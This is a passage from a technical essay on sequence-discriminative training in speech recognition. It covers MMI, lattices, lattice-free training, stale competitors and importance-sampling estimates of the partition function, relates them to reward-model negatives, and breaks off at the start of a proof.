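The six words combine into four transcriptions. "Send a new date" has weight 3 × 2 × 2 × 1 = 12, "sent a new date" has 8, "send anew date" has 3 and "sent anew date" has 2. The weights add up to 25.

The forward-backward algorithm finds this total without listing the transcriptions. The forward pass computes the total weight of all routes from the start to each point. The total is 1 at point 0, 3 + 2 = 5 at point 1, and 5 × 2 = 10 at point 2. Two words end at point 3, so its total is 10 × 2 + 5 × 1 = 25. The last word has weight 1, so the total at point 4 is also 25, which is Z(x) for this lattice.

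The backward pass does the same from the end, giving 1 at point 4, 1 at point 3, 2 at point 2, 5 at point 1 and 25 at point 0. A word's probability is the forward total where it starts, times its weight, times the backward total where it ends, divided by 25. For "anew" this is 5 × 1 × 1 / 25 = 0.2.

The last column of the table is the MMI gradient, which is 1 minus the word's probability if the word is in the correct transcription and 0 minus its probability otherwise. A list of two transcriptions would contain only "send a new date" and "sent a new date". It would give "send" and "sent" the same gradients as the lattice does, but "anew" would get no gradient.

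Each pass handles every word once, so the computation grows with the number of words in the lattice rather than the number of transcriptions. If a sentence had 20 places with two possible words each, 40 words would represent 1,048,576 transcriptions. This saving depends on the score splitting into separate contributions from the words. If a language model's score for each word depended on the previous word, "a" would score differently after "send" and after "sent", and the lattice would need two copies of it. A reward model's score doesn't split this way, so no two partial outputs would be safe to merge.

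### Lattices at scale

*Large Scale MMIE Training for Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition* (Woodland and Povey, 2000) applied this method to 265 hours of telephone conversations. Building the word lattices took over 1,300 processor-hours, about five times the length of the recordings. Two rounds of MMI training then lowered the word error rate from 44.4% to 41.8% on one test set and from 45.6% to 42.9% on another.

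The lattices contained much better transcriptions than the ones the recogniser ranked first. In a smaller experiment with 18 hours of speech, the top-ranked transcriptions of the training recordings had an error rate of 24.6%, while picking the best transcription in each lattice would have given 6.2%.

Woodland and Povey found that the sharpness of the probabilities mattered too. Recognisers need to give the language model extra weight because the acoustic model's scores are too extreme. They can multiply the language model's log-probability by some factor or divide the acoustic one by the same factor. Both give the same best transcription but different sums. Multiplying leaves the scores far apart, so a single transcription tends to dominate the sum. If every weight in the small lattice were raised to the tenth power, "send a new date" would make up 98% of the total and the gradient would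 almost vanish.

In the 18-hour experiment, dividing the acoustic scores lowered the error rate from 50.6% to 49.9% after two rounds, while multiplying the language model scores raised it to 51.3%. A large set of competitors helps little if the scores give nearly all the probability to one transcription.

### Lattice-free MMI

A lattice leaves out any transcription that the first recogniser scored as unlikely. *Purely sequence-trained neural networks for ASR based on lattice-free MMI* (Povey, Peddinti and colleagues, 2016) replaced the separate lattices with one graph for all recordings, made small enough for a graphics processor to sum over without pruning.

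To do this, they replaced the word-level language model with one for phones, the individual sounds of speech. The phone model predicts each phone from up to three previous ones and allows only three-phone sequences that occur in the training data. They also used one frame every 30 milliseconds instead of every 10, and trained on pieces of about 1.5 seconds. For Switchboard, a standard set of 300 hours of telephone conversations, the graph had about 24,000 states and 220,000 transitions. Summing over it took less than a fifth of the training time. The sum is exact for this graph, but the graph is an approximation because it contains no information about words.

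Their main comparison was with state-level minimum Bayes risk (sMBR), which maximises the expected number of frames whose sound label matches the correct transcription. The expectation weights each competing transcription by its probability. Unlike MMI, sMBR gives credit to transcriptions that are partly right. The table shows word error rates in percent.

| Task | Hours of training speech | Cross-entropy | Cross-entropy, then sMBR | Lattice-free MMI |
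| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AMI meetings, headset microphones | 80 | 25.1 | 23.8 | 22.4 |
| AMI meetings, distant microphone | 80 | 50.9 | 48.9 | 46.1 |
| TED-LIUM talks | 118 | 12.1 | 11.3 | 11.2 |
| Switchboard | 300 | 18.2 | 16.9 | 15.5 |
| LibriSpeech | 1,000 | 4.97 | 4.56 | 4.28 |
| Fisher and Switchboard | 2,100 | 15.4 | 14.5 | 13.3 |

Povey and colleagues summarise their results as covering five tasks with 100 to 2,100 hours of speech, although they list AMI at 80 hours. They report relative error reductions of about 11.5% over cross-entropy and 8% over cross-entropy followed by sMBR. The 11.5% figure is close to the average of the rows in their results table, but the 8% figure fits only the two telephone tasks. The average reduction over sMBR is 5.9%, because the reduction is about 6% on LibriSpeech and in both AMI conditions and under 1% on TED-LIUM.

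It is hard to say how much of this gain came from the fuller sum, because the lattice-free systems also had a different frame rate, simpler models of each phone and three added forms of regularisation. Together, the three forms of regularisation lowered one network's Switchboard error rate from 16.8% to 15.6%. The gain over cross-entropy also shrank with stronger networks, falling on Switchboard from 15% for a feed-forward network to under 3% for a bidirectional recurrent one, which processes the recording in both directions. A final round of sMBR on ordinary word lattices reduced errors by about another 2.5%, so the lattices were still useful even with the phone graph.

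Early results also suggested that the method was more sensitive to mistakes in the supposedly correct transcriptions.

### A closer comparison

Michel, Schlüter and Ney (2019), in *Comparison of Lattice-Free and Lattice-Based Sequence Discriminative Training Criteria for LVCSR*, removed several of these differences. They started lattice-based and lattice-free training from the same cross-entropy model, kept the usual frame rate and phone models, and gave both methods a word-level language model.

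The resulting Switchboard graph had 185,000 states. To fit the sum in memory, the researchers stored the forward totals only at intervals and recomputed the rest during the backward pass. The next table shows word error rates in percent on Switchboard and on Quaero, a set of broadcasts and podcasts. The lattice rows use whichever language model worked best.

| Training | Switchboard | Quaero |
| --- | --- | --- |
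| Cross-entropy | 14.4 | 14.2 |
| MMI, lattices | 14.3 | 13.4 |
| MMI, lattice-free | 14.2 | 13.8 |
| sMBR, lattices | 13.9 | 13.2 |
| sMBR, lattice-free | 14.3 | 13.8 |

Michel and colleagues conclude that lattice-free MMI is about as good as lattice-based MMI, and that lattice-based sMBR is better than every lattice-free criterion. The lattice-free runs could use only a unigram language model, which ignores context. When the Quaero lattices also used a unigram model, both forms of MMI reached 13.8%. Lattice-based sMBR's lead on Switchboard depended on a language model that uses the previous three words as context.

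When other conditions were similar, summing over everything in the graph gave no consistent advantage over summing over a lattice. Training time was also similar, at about 34 hours per epoch with the graph and 35 with lattices, not counting the time to build the lattices.

A lattice only approximates the sum, but its fixed word boundaries usefully limit how much of the recording the model can label as silence. The fuller sum removes that limit. When Michel and colleagues scaled the acoustic scores down to a tenth, a common choice with lattices, the model trained without a lattice labelled more and more frames as silence, and its Switchboard error rate rose to 26.0%, compared with 14.2% with unscaled scores.

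### Language models trained on a recogniser's mistakes

All these methods train the acoustic model. Roark, Saraclar and Collins (2006), in *Discriminative n-gram language modeling*, left the recogniser alone and trained a second model to choose among its transcriptions. This is the closest older relative of a reward model, since it assigns one score to a finished text that another system has written. The score is

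α₀ · (recogniser's log-probability) + Σ αⱼ · (number of times word sequence j occurs)

where the word sequences are up to three words long. It has the same form as Bakhtin and colleagues' joint model, which also adds a learned correction to a fixed generator's log-probability. The correction learns what this recogniser gets wrong. Roark and colleagues give the example of "the of", which people almost never write but a recogniser may produce too often, so it gets a negative weight.

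They trained the weights in two ways. If the current model ranks a competitor first, the perceptron algorithm adds the target's word-sequence counts to the weights and subtracts the competitor's. The other method maximises the target's log-probability among all the transcriptions in the lattice, with a penalty on large weights. The gradient of that log-probability is the target's counts minus the expected counts over the lattice.

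On a set of telephone conversations also used for tuning, the recogniser alone had an error rate of 39.2%. The perceptron lowered it to 37.9%, and the full sum lowered it to 37.4%. The perceptron, which uses one competitor at a time, therefore achieved 1.3 points of the full sum's 1.8-point reduction, a larger share than in Michel's lists of two. In both cases the competitor was the one hardest for the current model to reject.

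Replacing the lattices with lists of the 1,000 best transcriptions made almost no difference. The perceptron's error rate rose from 37.9% to 38.0%, and the full-sum method's stayed at 37.4%. Lists of 100 and 50 did worse, but Roark and colleagues shortened the lists for testing as well as training, so some of that loss may come from having fewer transcriptions to choose from during testing. The best transcriptions in the training lists of 50 had an error rate of 20.8%, compared with 16.7% for lists of 1,000 and 12.2% for lattices.

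They found the result encouraging for models whose features can't be used with lattices, such as features that depend on words far apart. Reward models are in this group, but a list of 1,000 is still far more than the single negative in most reward-model pairs.

Roark and colleagues normally used the lattice transcription with the fewest errors as the target. When they used the human transcription instead, the error rate at the best settings was 0.4 points higher, and the results depended more on the value of α₀. This is probably because human transcriptions contain word sequences the recogniser never produced. Giving those sequences a high weight helps to distinguish human transcriptions from the recogniser's, but not to choose among the recogniser's own. Source-labelled pairs have the same weakness when a person writes the winner and a model writes the loser.

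### Which of these choices still matter

In his dissertation, Michel doubts that the exact criterion makes much difference. In his experiments with traditional recognisers, MMI and sMBR both lowered the word error rate on Switchboard from 14.7% to 14.0%. On the harder LibriSpeech test set, they lowered it from 10.0% to 9.0% and 8.8%, respectively. He finds that most published gains over cross-entropy are between 5% and 10%, with no criterion consistently ahead. Research groups that settle on one usually choose sMBR or, more recently, lattice-free MMI.

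For encoder-decoder models, he even recommends skipping the sum over whole transcriptions. These models learn from their training text which words tend to follow one another, so they contain an internal language model. Adding an external language model counts some of the evidence about word order twice. To correct for this, a developer can estimate the internal model's log-probability and subtract it during recognition, similar to correcting a learned score for the distribution of its negatives.

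With a stronger baseline model, the error rate on the harder LibriSpeech test set was 4.6%. MMI training alone lowered it to 4.5%, and the subtraction lowered it to 4.4% with or without MMI training. Michel concludes that MMI training had helped mostly by suppressing the internal language model, but acknowledges that another group found the two gains to be complementary.

He instead recommends combining the two models one token at a time during training and still applying the subtraction. This requires only a sum over the vocabulary at each position, and it reached 4.2% on the same test set.

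## What did speech researchers find when they changed the source of the competitors?

In MMI training, the competing transcriptions usually come from a worse recogniser than the one researchers are trying to build. It has a weaker language model and an acoustic model that has not yet had MMI training. The University of Edinburgh's lecture slides *Sequence Discriminative Training* describe both as normal practice. Researchers weakened the language model to reduce errors on new recordings. They kept using the old acoustic model's competitors to save computation, but in a long enough training run this ruined the recogniser.

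### Why weaken the language model?

An acoustic model has to learn to separate similar sounds, but a good language model can hide its mistakes. Suppose the acoustic model scores a recording of "send a new date" as twice as likely under the wrong transcription, "sent a new date", as under the correct one. If a strong language model gives the correct sentence 100 times the probability of the wrong one, the wrong transcription has 2/(2 + 100), or about 2%, of their combined probability, and MMI training pushes its score down with a weight of only 0.02. With a unigram language model, which uses only the frequency of each word, and with "send" and "sent" equally common, the wrong transcription has two thirds of the combined probability, so training pushes its score down 34 times as strongly.

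The strong language model would have corrected this mistake during recognition, but the acoustic model would still confuse the two final consonants. In a new recording, the surrounding words might not show which consonant is correct.

Woodland and Povey (2000) note in *Large Scale Discriminative Training for Speech Recognition* that MMI training often removes many errors on the training recordings but far fewer on new ones. They weakened the language model because they expected the resulting larger set of confusable transcriptions to narrow the difference. They credit the idea to Schlüter, Müller and colleagues (1999), who reported in *Interdependence of Language Models and Discriminative Training* that training with a unigram model gave better test results, even though they used a bigram or trigram for recognition. A bigram predicts each word from the previous one, and a trigram from the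 previous two.

However, Woodland and Povey mention in a footnote that a trigram model had generated the lattices in that work. In lattice-based training, a language model helps determine which transcriptions enter the lattice and contributes to their weights in the sum. Schlüter and colleagues used the unigram model only for the weights, so it made some of the trigram's less likely transcriptions count for more but couldn't add new ones.

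Povey and Woodland (2001), in *Improved Discriminative Training Techniques for Large Vocabulary Continuous Speech Recognition*, also used a bigram to build the lattices and a unigram to weight them. They trained on 66 hours of people reading from the Wall Street Journal. Averaged over two test sets, their largest model had a word error rate of 9.63% before MMI training. MMI lowered it to 9.42% with bigram weights and 9.10% with unigram weights.

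These two runs also balanced the acoustic and language model scores differently. The unigram run divided the acoustic scores, while the bigram run multiplied the language model scores. The 18-hour telephone experiment described earlier showed that this choice alone can determine whether MMI training helps or hurts, so it isn't clear how much of the 0.32-point difference came from the language model. Povey and Woodland say that their most complex models for telephone speech didn't improve unless they used a unigram language model and also divided the acoustic scores.

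Unigram models haven't always worked best, either. In the Quaero experiments by Michel and colleagues, lattice-based MMI did slightly worse with a unigram model than with the best language model they tried.

### How wide should the competition be?

Frame discrimination, an older technique, uses a much broader set of competitors. It drops the lattice and lets all the recogniser's sound models compete in every frame, weighted by how often each occurs in training. No vocabulary or language model restricts the competitors, so they include sequences of sounds that couldn't form words. Woodland and Povey suggest this may be too broad, because the acoustic model learns to avoid confusions that would never occur in practice.

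In Povey and Woodland's experiment with 68 hours of telephone speech, frame discrimination lowered the error rate from 46.0% to 44.8%, while MMI lowered it to 43.9%. So frame discrimination gave a little over half of MMI's improvement, even with very implausible competitors. On the Wall Street Journal task, frame discrimination had an average error rate of 9.42%, the same as MMI with bigram weights.

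A unigram lattice is much less extreme than this, because each transcription still has to be plausible under the acoustic model. The lattice for "send a new date" can include "sent anew date" but not "please call my brother". Weakening the language model therefore adds transcriptions that the acoustic model could confuse with the correct one.

A weak text generator has no such second filter. If a small model writes the losing replies to the professor's email, they may be worse than the policy's replies in every respect. They may also replace subtly wrong replies, since most reward-model pairs have room for only one negative.

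### A weak language model and a short list

*Investigating the Effect of Language Models in Sequence Discriminative Training* (2023) tested what happens when the weak model's transcriptions do replace better ones. Yang, Zhou and colleagues separated the language model's two roles, using one model to find the competitors and another to weight them. The neural transducers they trained processed each recording frame by frame, outputting either nothing or a phoneme, one of the distinct sounds of a language.

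The researchers first trained on LibriSpeech with cross-entropy. They then used MMI training with a fixed list of four transcriptions per recording, always including the correct one. The stronger option was a 4-gram language model, which predicts each word from the previous three. The table shows error rates in percent on the harder development set. All results used the 4-gram model for recognition.

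| Model used to find the list | Model used for the weights | Substitutions | Deletions | Insertions | Word error rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No MMI training | – | 4.7 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 6.0 |
| 4-gram | 4-gram | 4.6 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 5.8 |
| 4-gram | Unigram | 4.7 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 5.9 |
| Unigram | Unigram | 5.0 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 6.3 |

Using a unigram model to weight the competitors made the transducer 0.1 points worse. Using one to find the competitors as well made it another 0.4 points worse, which left it performing worse than before MMI training.

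Yang and colleagues attribute the damage to the competitors' length. When they used the unigram model for recognition, the output had three times as many deletions as insertions, so its transcriptions were generally too short. A transducer trained against such competitors can lower its loss by making short transcriptions less likely, whatever the recording contains. The error rates fit this explanation. Deletions fell by half, but insertions rose from 0.6% to 1.0% and substitutions increased too.

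Summing over many more transcriptions didn't help. A lattice-free version with the unigram model had an error rate of 6.4%. A different search method, which produced fewer overly short transcriptions, had an error rate of 6.1%, still no better than skipping MMI training. With a much stronger transformer language model for recognition, the error rate on the harder test set was 4.6% both without MMI training and after training on the unigram's lists. Training on the 4-gram's lists lowered it to 4.2% with unigram weights and 4.1% with 4-gram weights.

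The amount of context used to weight the competitors mattered much less. In other experiments, Yang and colleagues summed over phoneme sequences instead of using a list, and varied the phoneme language model. Its perplexity ranged from 79, when every phoneme was equally likely, to 5, when the model used the full history. The error rate on the harder test set only moved from 4.4% to 4.3%. They also got 4.3% with a list of four transcriptions found by the 4-gram model and weighted with a phoneme model, even though the sum covered many more competitors.

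Weak language models have worked well in lattices partly because a lattice can hold thousands of transcriptions, which leaves room for both the weak model's extra ones and those a strong model would have found. In a list of four, each poor competitor takes the place of a better one.

### Competitors that are too close to the target

Competitors can also be too similar to the target, the output that training is supposed to favour. Wang, Gales and Woodland (2007), in *Unsupervised Training for Mandarin Broadcast News and Conversation Transcription*, faced this problem when they used a recogniser's own output in place of human transcriptions. If the same recogniser had produced the competitors, the best competitor would have been identical to the target. They therefore used a weaker language model and a less thoroughly trained acoustic model to generate the competitors.

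Even so, the best competitor was closer to the automatic transcription than to the human one. On news broadcasts, it differed from the human transcriptions in 22.2% of characters, from the automatic ones in 17.9%, and from the recogniser's most confident transcriptions in 14.0%.

Wang, Gales and Woodland then added just over 300 hours of recordings to a system trained on 185 hours. Their best results came from minimum phone error training, a relative of sMBR that counts correct phones instead of correct frames. With human transcriptions of the added recordings, the character error rate on news fell from 13.6% to 11.5%, but with the most confident automatic transcriptions it fell only to 12.6%, about half the improvement. Maximum likelihood training, which uses no competitors, kept about three quarters of its improvement with the automatic transcriptions. On broadcast conversations, minimum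 phone error training kept less than a fifth of its improvement.

Mistakes in the automatic transcriptions must account for some of this loss, since they were much more common in conversations. Selecting the most confident transcriptions removes mistakes and also brings the competitors closer, but on news it improved minimum phone error training by only 0.1 points, compared with 0.3 for maximum likelihood training.

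### Training against old competitors

Keeping the competitors up to date takes a lot of computation. For each hour of speech in Povey and Woodland's telephone recordings, building the lattices took about seven hours of processing, while one iteration of MMI training took about 24 minutes. Rebuilding the lattices each time would have made an iteration take roughly 18 times as long, so trainers normally keep the lattices from the starting model, known as the seed model.

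Wegmann (2010), in *Approximations to the MMI criterion and their effect on lattice-based MMI*, studied the effect of this shortcut over a long training run. He trained a deliberately small acoustic model on 66 hours of Wall Street Journal speech from 284 speakers. The model had 1,500 sound states, each with a single bell-shaped distribution over acoustic features. He built the lattices from the seed model with a weak bigram language model and ran 100 iterations of extended Baum-Welch, the usual MMI algorithm for such models.

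The word error rate on about an hour of test speech fell from 17.7% for the seed model to 11.6% after 14 iterations of MMI training. It began to climb steadily after 20 iterations, passed 17.7% after 60, and reached 42.4% after 100. The MMI criterion, computed on the lattices, rose throughout. When Wegmann ran 100 iterations of ordinary maximum likelihood training instead, the error rate settled near 17.7%.

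Researchers had usually called this kind of decline overtraining, meaning that the model had become too specialised to its training data. Wegmann tested that explanation by running recognition on the training recordings, once with a full search for the best transcription and once with the search restricted to the original lattices. He also repeated the training with new lattices at every iteration. The table shows word error rates on the training recordings, in percent.

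| Iteration | Fixed lattices, full search | Fixed lattices, restricted choice | New lattices, full search |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 28.3 | 28.3 | 28.3 |
| 10 | 17.6 | 15.4 | 17.4 |
| 30 | 14.9 | 9.3 | 13.3 |
| 60 | 19.3 | 6.1 | 12.5 |
| 100 | 57.3 | 2.6 | 12.3 |

After 100 iterations with fixed lattices, the model got more than half the words wrong on recordings it had trained on, unless it only had to choose among the seed model's transcriptions. It had become very good at rejecting the seed model's incorrect transcriptions, but very bad at rejecting any others. Specialising in the training data would not by itself explain this result, because a model that had done only that should do well on that data.

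Generating new lattices at every iteration removed the problem. The test error rate fell to 10.1% after 36 iterations and then stayed between 10.1% and 10.9%. The criterion also stopped rising and fluctuated within a narrow range.

### What happens to the missing transcriptions?

The small lattice for "send a new date" shows how this can happen. Its four transcriptions had a total weight of 25, of which the correct one had 12. If all the transcriptions outside the lattice, such as "sand a new date", have a combined weight of 0.1, leaving them out barely changes the correct transcription's probability, which is 0.480 without them and 0.478 with them.

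MMI training on the lattice lowers the scores of "sent" and "anew", but it never directly lowers the score of "sand", because "sand" isn't in the sum. That score still changes, since "sand" shares sound models with words that are in the sum. Suppose that after many iterations the correct transcription has a weight of 6, its competitors in the lattice have a total weight of 0.5, and the transcriptions outside the lattice have grown to a total of 20. The correct transcription's probability on the lattice is 6/6.5, or 0.92. Its true probability is 6/26.5, or 0.23, and the recogniser will probably output something else.

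The correct transcription's weight fell in this example, as it did in Wegmann's experiment. There, its log-likelihood declined steadily over the 100 iterations, while the lattice's total declined faster and approached it. The criterion depends only on the difference between them, so it kept improving. Wegmann conjectures that the criterion has no maximum at any finite parameter values, and that the parameters would have kept growing if he had continued. A more cautious setting of the training algorithm only slowed this down.

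Missing transcriptions were only part of the cause. The lattices also fixed each phone's start and end times, which excluded other ways of matching the same words to the recording. In another run, Wegmann updated these times at every iteration but kept the seed model's transcriptions. The test error rate reached 11.5% after 15 iterations and later rose much more slowly, to 18.2% after about 340. On the training recordings, a full search gave only 12.2% after 100 iterations, compared with 57.3% when the times were fixed as well.

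The missing transcriptions, however, made the criterion too optimistic within the first nine iterations, while the outdated times had no noticeable effect until after iteration 27. A reward model scores a text without matching it to a recording, so the slow decline is a closer parallel than the collapse for stale negatives.

Wegmann's acoustic model was very small even for 2010, and hardly anyone would train for 100 iterations. Stopping after 14 iterations with the original lattices gave 6.1 points of improvement, compared with 7.6 with new lattices. But finding that stopping point requires testing on separate recordings, because the problem doesn't show up in the criterion.

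Another precaution is to combine MMI with some maximum likelihood training, which directly raises the likelihood of the correct transcription. Povey and Woodland tried this on 68 hours of telephone speech. After eight iterations, a mixture of 70% MMI and 30% maximum likelihood gave error rates of 43.6% and 44.2% on two test sets, compared with 44.2% and 44.3% for MMI alone. The mixture also kept the parameters closer to those of the starting model.

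### Refreshing lattices and dropping frames

Regenerating lattices has made less difference in ordinary training runs, which stop much sooner. In *Sequence-discriminative training of deep neural networks*, Veselý, Ghoshal and colleagues (2013) trained on Switchboard telephone conversations and generated the lattices with a neural network and a unigram language model. In their 110-hour experiments, new lattices after the first pass through the data gave a small improvement, and new ones after the second pass gave none. This fits Wegmann's result, since his runs with fixed and new lattices had nearly the same test error for the first ten iterations.

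Speech researchers found a larger problem where the correct transcription was missing from part of the lattice. The upward push on a correct sound label normally shrinks as the label's probability in the lattice rises. If the lattice doesn't contain the label at that point, this probability is always zero, so the push stays at its maximum no matter how much the network improves.

Trainers often prevent this by adding the correct transcription to the lattice, as Wegmann did. Veselý and colleagues argue that this makes sense only if the recogniser's search failed to find that transcription. The human transcription might also be wrong, or the speech might be unlike anything the network can handle. In those cases, the network should learn less from the speech rather than more. Instead of adding the transcription, Veselý and colleagues dropped the affected frames from the gradient. This removed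 2.5% of the training data, mostly in stretches shorter than half a second.

Dropping the frames made training more stable. Without this step, MMI results began to deteriorate after two passes. Nearly all the benefit came on CallHome conversations, which were less like the training data than the Switchboard ones. With the full 300 hours of training speech, MMI lowered the error rate across both kinds of conversation from 20.0% to 18.8%, and sMBR lowered it to 18.4%. Competing transcriptions account for only part of such gains. In the 110-hour experiments, about half of MMI's improvement came from matching the correct transcriptions to the recordings more accurately, which also helped cross-entropy training.

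Another option, which takes less computation, is to keep the old transcriptions and update only how they line up with the recording. Haider, Ng and colleagues (2022) did this with very large datasets at Apple in *A Treatise on FST Lattice Based MMI Training*. An alignment assigns a sound label to every frame of the recording, and a standard lattice keeps only the best alignment of each transcription according to the seed model. The researchers instead stored several alignments of each transcription and used the current model to choose the best one during training. This made the lattices five times as large but avoided running the recogniser again.

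Standard MMI training on 18,000 hours of Mandarin lowered the error rate on one dictation test from 7.50% to 6.57%, and updating the alignments lowered it further to 6.29%. Across four Mandarin test sets, the update reduced errors by 2.3% to 4.3% relative to standard MMI training, though Haider and colleagues give the upper figure as 4.6%. With 2,800 hours of British English, the error rate fell from 6.16% to 6.02% on requests to a voice assistant and from 6.57% to 6.53% on dictation.

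Updating the competitors helped, but updating the correct transcription's alignment made results worse. When Haider and colleagues also let the current model choose that alignment, without changing the competitors' alignments, English dictation errors rose from 6.57% to 7.26%. They suggest that a changing target undoes earlier progress, because raising the probability of one alignment can lower that of the previous one.

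### Learning from a weaker recogniser's hypotheses

A weaker system's outputs can be the right competitors for training a model that will only ever choose among that system's outputs. This was true of Roark and colleagues' second model, and it is true of the larger language models that rescore lattices from a recogniser that uses a small, fast language model. These larger models have usually learned only from correct text, without examples of a recogniser's mistakes.

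Francis, Ash and Williams (2018), in *Discriminative Training of RNNLMs with the Average Word Error Criterion*, fine-tuned a recurrent neural network language model that had already learned from 2.5 billion words of English. They used lattices of competing transcriptions, which a recogniser with a small n-gram model had produced from 2,000 hours of speech. The loss was the expected number of word errors across the transcriptions in each lattice, so each competitor counted according to its errors and not simply as a loser because the weaker system had produced it.

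Across seven test sets, the average word error rate was 23.2% with a 4-gram model alone and 21.5% with the neural network added. Fine-tuning the network on the lattices lowered the average to 21.1%, with improvements on all seven sets. To check whether the network had merely adapted to the vocabulary of the recordings, Francis and colleagues also fine-tuned it on the correct transcriptions without competitors. The error rate was then 21.4%, so most of the improvement depended on the recogniser's mistakes.

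Some of what the network learned was again about length. Language models trained on ordinary text tend to favour short transcriptions because every added word lowers the total probability. After fine-tuning, deletions fell from 28,911 to 27,609, while insertions rose from 4,866 to 5,147 and substitutions rose by 87. Yang and colleagues' transducers had also traded deletions for insertions, but they started with equal numbers of both. The neural network started with six times as many deletions as insertions, so the shift reduced the total number of errors.

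The lattices also didn't go out of date as training progressed, because the recogniser that produced them stayed the same. The same recogniser produced the lattices used in testing, so the neural network never had to reject a transcription from outside the lattice. But it also couldn't recover the correct transcription if the lattice didn't contain it. Even choosing the best transcription in every test lattice would have left an error rate of 13.6%.

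## How do sampled negatives compare with a lattice?

A lattice leaves out low-scoring outputs, while sampling misses any output the generator didn't happen to produce. The example with three replies to the professor is small enough that we can compare each method's result with the full sum.

Suppose the model in training gives the good reply an exponentiated score of 50, the subtly wrong one 48 and the grossly wrong one 2. Then Z(x) = 100, and the model's probabilities are 0.50, 0.48 and 0.02, the same as the strong policy's. If the training data contain the good reply, exact maximum likelihood pushes the three scores by +0.50, −0.48 and −0.02.

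### Leaving terms out

A lattice that keeps every reply with a probability of at least 0.05 drops the grossly wrong one, leaving a sum of 98. Every term in Z(x) is positive, so leaving some out always makes the sum too small. The error in log Z(x) is the logarithm of the share that remains, here log 0.98 = −0.02. The three pushes become +0.49, −0.49 and 0. This is harmless while the missing reply has only 2% of the probability, but omissions can cause harm when the missing outputs gain probability, as in Wegmann's long training run.

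A short list of transcriptions can miss most of the probability that a lattice captures. Wynands, Michel and colleagues measured this in *Efficient Sequence Training of Attention Models using Approximative Recombination* (2021), using experiments on merging partial transcriptions that Michel's dissertation also describes. For the recogniser with only five tokens of context, merging was almost exact, and the resulting lattice typically held about 2.8 times as much total probability as a list of eight transcriptions. The list's log Z(x) was therefore too low by at least 1, yet training with it gave a word error rate only 0.2 points worse. A large error in Z(x) doesn't necessarily do much damage if the list contains the competitors that the recogniser is most likely to choose.

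### Sampling from the model itself

Pushing down equally on every reply sampled from the current model gives the right gradient on average, but a single sample is noisy. Half the time it is the good reply, so the upward and downward pushes cancel. Ten samples miss the grossly wrong reply 82% of the time, but sampling never permanently excludes a reply.

These draws don't determine Z(x), because multiplying all three exponentiated scores by ten would leave the probabilities unchanged. This doesn't matter for training, which needs only the gradient of log Z(x).

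However, the pairwise loss multiplies each draw's push by the probability of the wrong order, which is 0.49 for the subtly wrong reply and 0.04 for the grossly wrong one. The draws already favour high-scoring replies, and this weighting favours them further.

### Sampling from a weaker generator

The weak generator writes the good reply 20% of the time, the subtly wrong one 10% and the grossly wrong one 70%. The strong policy writes the grossly wrong reply only 2% of the time, and the lattice dropped it.

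Suppose a trainer puts many of these samples into the ranking objective without correcting for their source. Their average exponentiated score is 0.2 × 50 + 0.1 × 48 + 0.7 × 2 = 16.2. This is an accurate estimate of the wrong quantity:

Σ q(y|x) exp(s(x,y)), summed over every possible output y

In this sum, the good reply has 62% of the total, the subtly wrong one 30% and the grossly wrong one 9%. The pushes are therefore +0.38, −0.30 and −0.09, and more samples would only reduce the noise in them. This is why the score absorbs q and becomes a density ratio.

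Importance sampling corrects the sum by dividing each exponentiated score by the probability that the generator gave that output. With N samples, the estimate is

Ẑ(x) = (1/N) · Σ exp(s(x,yᵢ)) / q(yᵢ|x), summed over i = 1, …, N

The three possible terms are 250, 480 and 2.9, and their average under the weak generator is 0.2 × 250 + 0.1 × 480 + 0.7 × 2.9 = 100. In general, q cancels from the expected value and leaves Σ exp(s(x,y)), which is Z(x). The estimate is therefore unbiased (correct on average) for any number of samples, as long as q is positive for every output.

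The same isn't true of log Z(x), the quantity in the training objective. The logarithm curves downwards, so an underestimate of Z(x) lowers the log more than an equally large overestimate raises it. By Jensen's inequality, the average of log Ẑ(x) can't exceed log Z(x). With a single sample, Ẑ(x) is 2.9 in 70% of cases, and log Ẑ(x) averages 2.46 when log Z(x) is 4.61.

With 100 samples, log Ẑ(x) is too low by about 0.013 on average, less than the lattice's 0.020. But Ẑ(x) has a random error of about 16%, compared with the lattice's fixed error of 2%. Reducing the random error to 2% would take about 6,400 samples.

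### What 100 samples are worth

Dividing the three terms by Z(x) gives importance weights of 2.5, 4.8 and 0.03, the ratios of the strong policy's probabilities to the weak generator's. The effective sample size is roughly how many samples from the policy itself would be equally informative. It is N divided by the average squared weight, which is

0.2 × 2.5² + 0.1 × 4.8² + 0.7 × 0.03² ≈ 3.55

The effective sample size of 100 weak samples is about 28. *Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling* (2020) relates this number to the chi-squared divergence, which measures the mismatch between two distributions and equals the average squared weight minus one.

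Longer outputs can require many more samples. *The sample size required in importance sampling* (Chatterjee and Diaconis, 2015) shows that, in a fairly general setting, about exp(KL) samples are necessary and sufficient for accurate estimation, where KL is the divergence of the target distribution from the sampling distribution. In the example, the divergence is 1.14 nats (natural-log units), which means about three samples. But the divergence accumulates over the tokens of a text. If the policy and the weak generator differ by an average of 0.2 nats per token, a 100-token reply has a divergence of 20 nats and needs about 485 million samples.

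The expected squared error can be infinite even when the KL divergence is finite. *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026), a paper on estimating the probability of rare events, gives an example. The squared error can be dominated by a few very large weights because it squares them, whereas the KL divergence averages their logarithms.

Small samples can also hide the problem. Ten draws from the weak generator include no subtly wrong reply 35% of the time, and nearly half of Z(x) is then missing in a way that can't be detected from the weights of the other replies. *Advances in Importance Sampling* (2021) attributes such problems to the heavy right tail of the weights when the sampling distribution fits badly, and describes capping the weights as one remedy. In the example, capping the terms at 300 would affect only the subtly wrong reply. It would lower the average estimate from 100 to 82, and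 with 100 samples the overall error would be larger than without the cap.

### How quickly the bias in log Z(x) shrinks

Cheng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Behavior Policy Optimization*, give a bound on this bias. They train language models on mathematics problems, using a program that gives 1 for a correct answer, 0.1 for a readable wrong one and 0 for an unreadable one. For such a reward r, the partition function of the best policy is

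Z(x) = average of exp( r(x,y)/β ) over answers y from the reference policy

They estimate it once for each prompt from N reference answers and then keep it fixed. This is importance sampling with the reference policy as the generator. Its probability appears in both the target and the sampling distribution, so it cancels and leaves exp(r/β) as the weight. Their bound is

0 ≤ log Z(x) − average of log Ẑ(x) ≤ σ² / (2N·a²)

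where σ² is the variance of the weights and a is a positive number that no weight falls below. The bound assumes that the N answers are independent samples from the reference policy and that σ² is finite.

The proof expands the logarithm around Z(x):

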